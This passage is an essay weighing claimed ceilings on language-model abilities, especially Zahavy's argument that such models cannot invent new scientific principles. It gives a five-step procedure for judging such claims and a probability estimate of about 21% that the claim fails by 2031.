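Weather forecasting has a limit that comes from physics. Tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until, within weeks, a forecast for a particular day is worthless. If the errors double every two days, halving them at the start adds only two days to the forecast, and halving them again adds another two. Under LeCun's formula, each halving of the error rate doubles the length of text a model can write at the same success rate, so steady improvement extends the limit much more than it does in forecasting.

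A claimed limit can rest on a correct theorem about the wrong thing. Sikka and Sikka (2025) observed in *Hallucination Stations* that a language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of a given length, whatever the question. One small model does about 109 billion operations on a 17-token input. A theorem from 1965 shows that some problems need more steps than any such fixed amount allows, so they concluded that a model given one of these problems must fail. Early in 2026, Landymore reported the result to a wider public in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

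The theorem limits people and laptops too. A model repeats the arithmetic for every token it writes, so it does more computation when it writes a longer answer, and a model that can run programs can pass the work to an ordinary computer. Sikka and Sikka doubted that long working would be enough, because many problems need far more of it than any model is allowed to write, but they granted that several models together could do more. One of their examples is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing all of the possible routes, about 60 million billion. A delivery firm can use a short route without proving that it is the shortest.

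An absurd consequence sometimes reveals a bad assumption behind a claimed limit. Kalai and Vempala's theorem on hallucination assumes that no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than another. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) shows that, under this assumption, no learning algorithm could discover anything. The paper instead assumes a small "frontier" of promising conjectures surrounded by a vast number of falsehoods.

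### A procedure

These cases suggest five steps for judging a new ceiling claim:

1. Name the technology, on the narrow or the broad reading, and the level of performance that the claim rules out.
2. Look for a proof, and compare its assumptions with the systems people use.
3. Ask what change would get round the limit, and whether anyone is working on it.
4. Find the trend, and ask whether anything would stop it short.
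5. Set a date and give a probability.

### Can a language model make Einstein's jump?

In *LLMs can't jump* (27 January 2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a more careful claim about the limits of current AI than most of those from 2023. He starts from a letter in which Albert Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to basic assumptions, followed by logical deduction of testable results. Zahavy grants that language models have mastered finding patterns in data and are quickly learning deduction. He also grants them ordinary abduction, which is choosing the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease (The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*). He denies that they can invent an explanation for which no wording exists yet.

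His example is general relativity. When Einstein began, experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity acts on all bodies alike, as Newton's theory required. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined a person in free fall, who feels no weight. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of arriving at them. He proposes adding world models, simulations in which a program can act and observe the results.

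*The technology and the threshold.* The claim covers language models that can search and run code but have no separately trained world model. The model should have to find a new basic principle in any natural science, without people supplying the idea, that correctly predicts an experimental result accepted theory gets wrong. This is fairer than requiring a discovery like general relativity, which nearly all physicists would miss too. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) explains why it is hard to verify that a model has found a new principle. Nobody outside the AI companies can search the training data for an earlier version of the idea, companies keep updating their models, and researchers often leave out the transcripts of their own prompts. A convincing case would therefore need a fixed model, a full transcript and a thorough search of the literature.

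Zahavy argues from one episode in the history of physics and offers no proof. He assumes that a system will abandon a theory only after finding a mismatch with data. But he also thinks an AI could notice that a constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time, and a contradiction between theories is also a reason to look for a new one. He replies that spotting a contradiction is easier than resolving it, which is true but does not make resolving it impossible.

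He also assumes that Einstein's route, through imagined bodily sensation, is the only one. LeCun, who has left Meta and reportedly raised $1 billion for a company that builds world models (Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), argues along similar lines. In November 2026 he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 100 terabytes through the eyes, as much as all the public text on the internet (杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*). The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) mentions a counterexample, the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller, who received almost none of that visual data. Her case shows that a mind doesn't need it, though she still had touch and a body.

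Zahavy himself names world models as a way around the limit, and his employer is already building them. A language model could also write a simulation in ordinary code and run experiments in it. But if developers add trained world models first, there will be few systems of the kind he described left that could disprove his claim.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tested one part of Einstein's jump. It gave 14 models incomplete mathematical structures that have an obvious completion, then added rules that excluded it. In the simplest case, the obvious way to fill a gap is with a single point. The added rules allow at most three points and require a swap that changes something, and the only answer is one point that stays still and two that trade places. The models gave the obvious completion in one of 13,300 answers, and three of them solved 159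 of 162 problems in the main set. The test did not cover finding the rules, which Einstein had to do himself.

Real science offers a little more evidence. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) reports that an AI system, Co-Scientist, generated hypotheses with predictions that laboratories later confirmed, and describes Zahavy's limit as debated. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are weaker evidence because they were mostly proofs and counterexamples within existing rules, which he had conceded AI could produce. No result so far meets the threshold above, so there is no success rate to extrapolate.

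*The date and the probability.* By 31 December 2031, three things would have to happen for the claim to fail:

| Condition | Probability, given the ones above it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A language model becomes able to propose such a principle | 70% | No proof stands in the way, and forecasters have repeatedly underrated new abilities |
| Someone tests the principle and confirms it in time | 50% | Such principles are rare, and experiments are slow |
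| The model has no separately trained world model | 60% | Developers are already working on adding them |

The product is 21%. Its factors are judgements rather than measurements, and the second is the hardest to judge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" (Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Even Einstein's general theory of relativity had no new prediction pass a test until the eclipse of 1919, four years after he proposed it.

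A 21% chance is about ten times what "structurally incapable" implies, but Zahavy's claim would still probably be judged "held so far" at the end of 2031. If a model passed a version of Shi and colleagues' test in which it had to find the rules itself, the first probability should rise to about 90% and the product to 27%.
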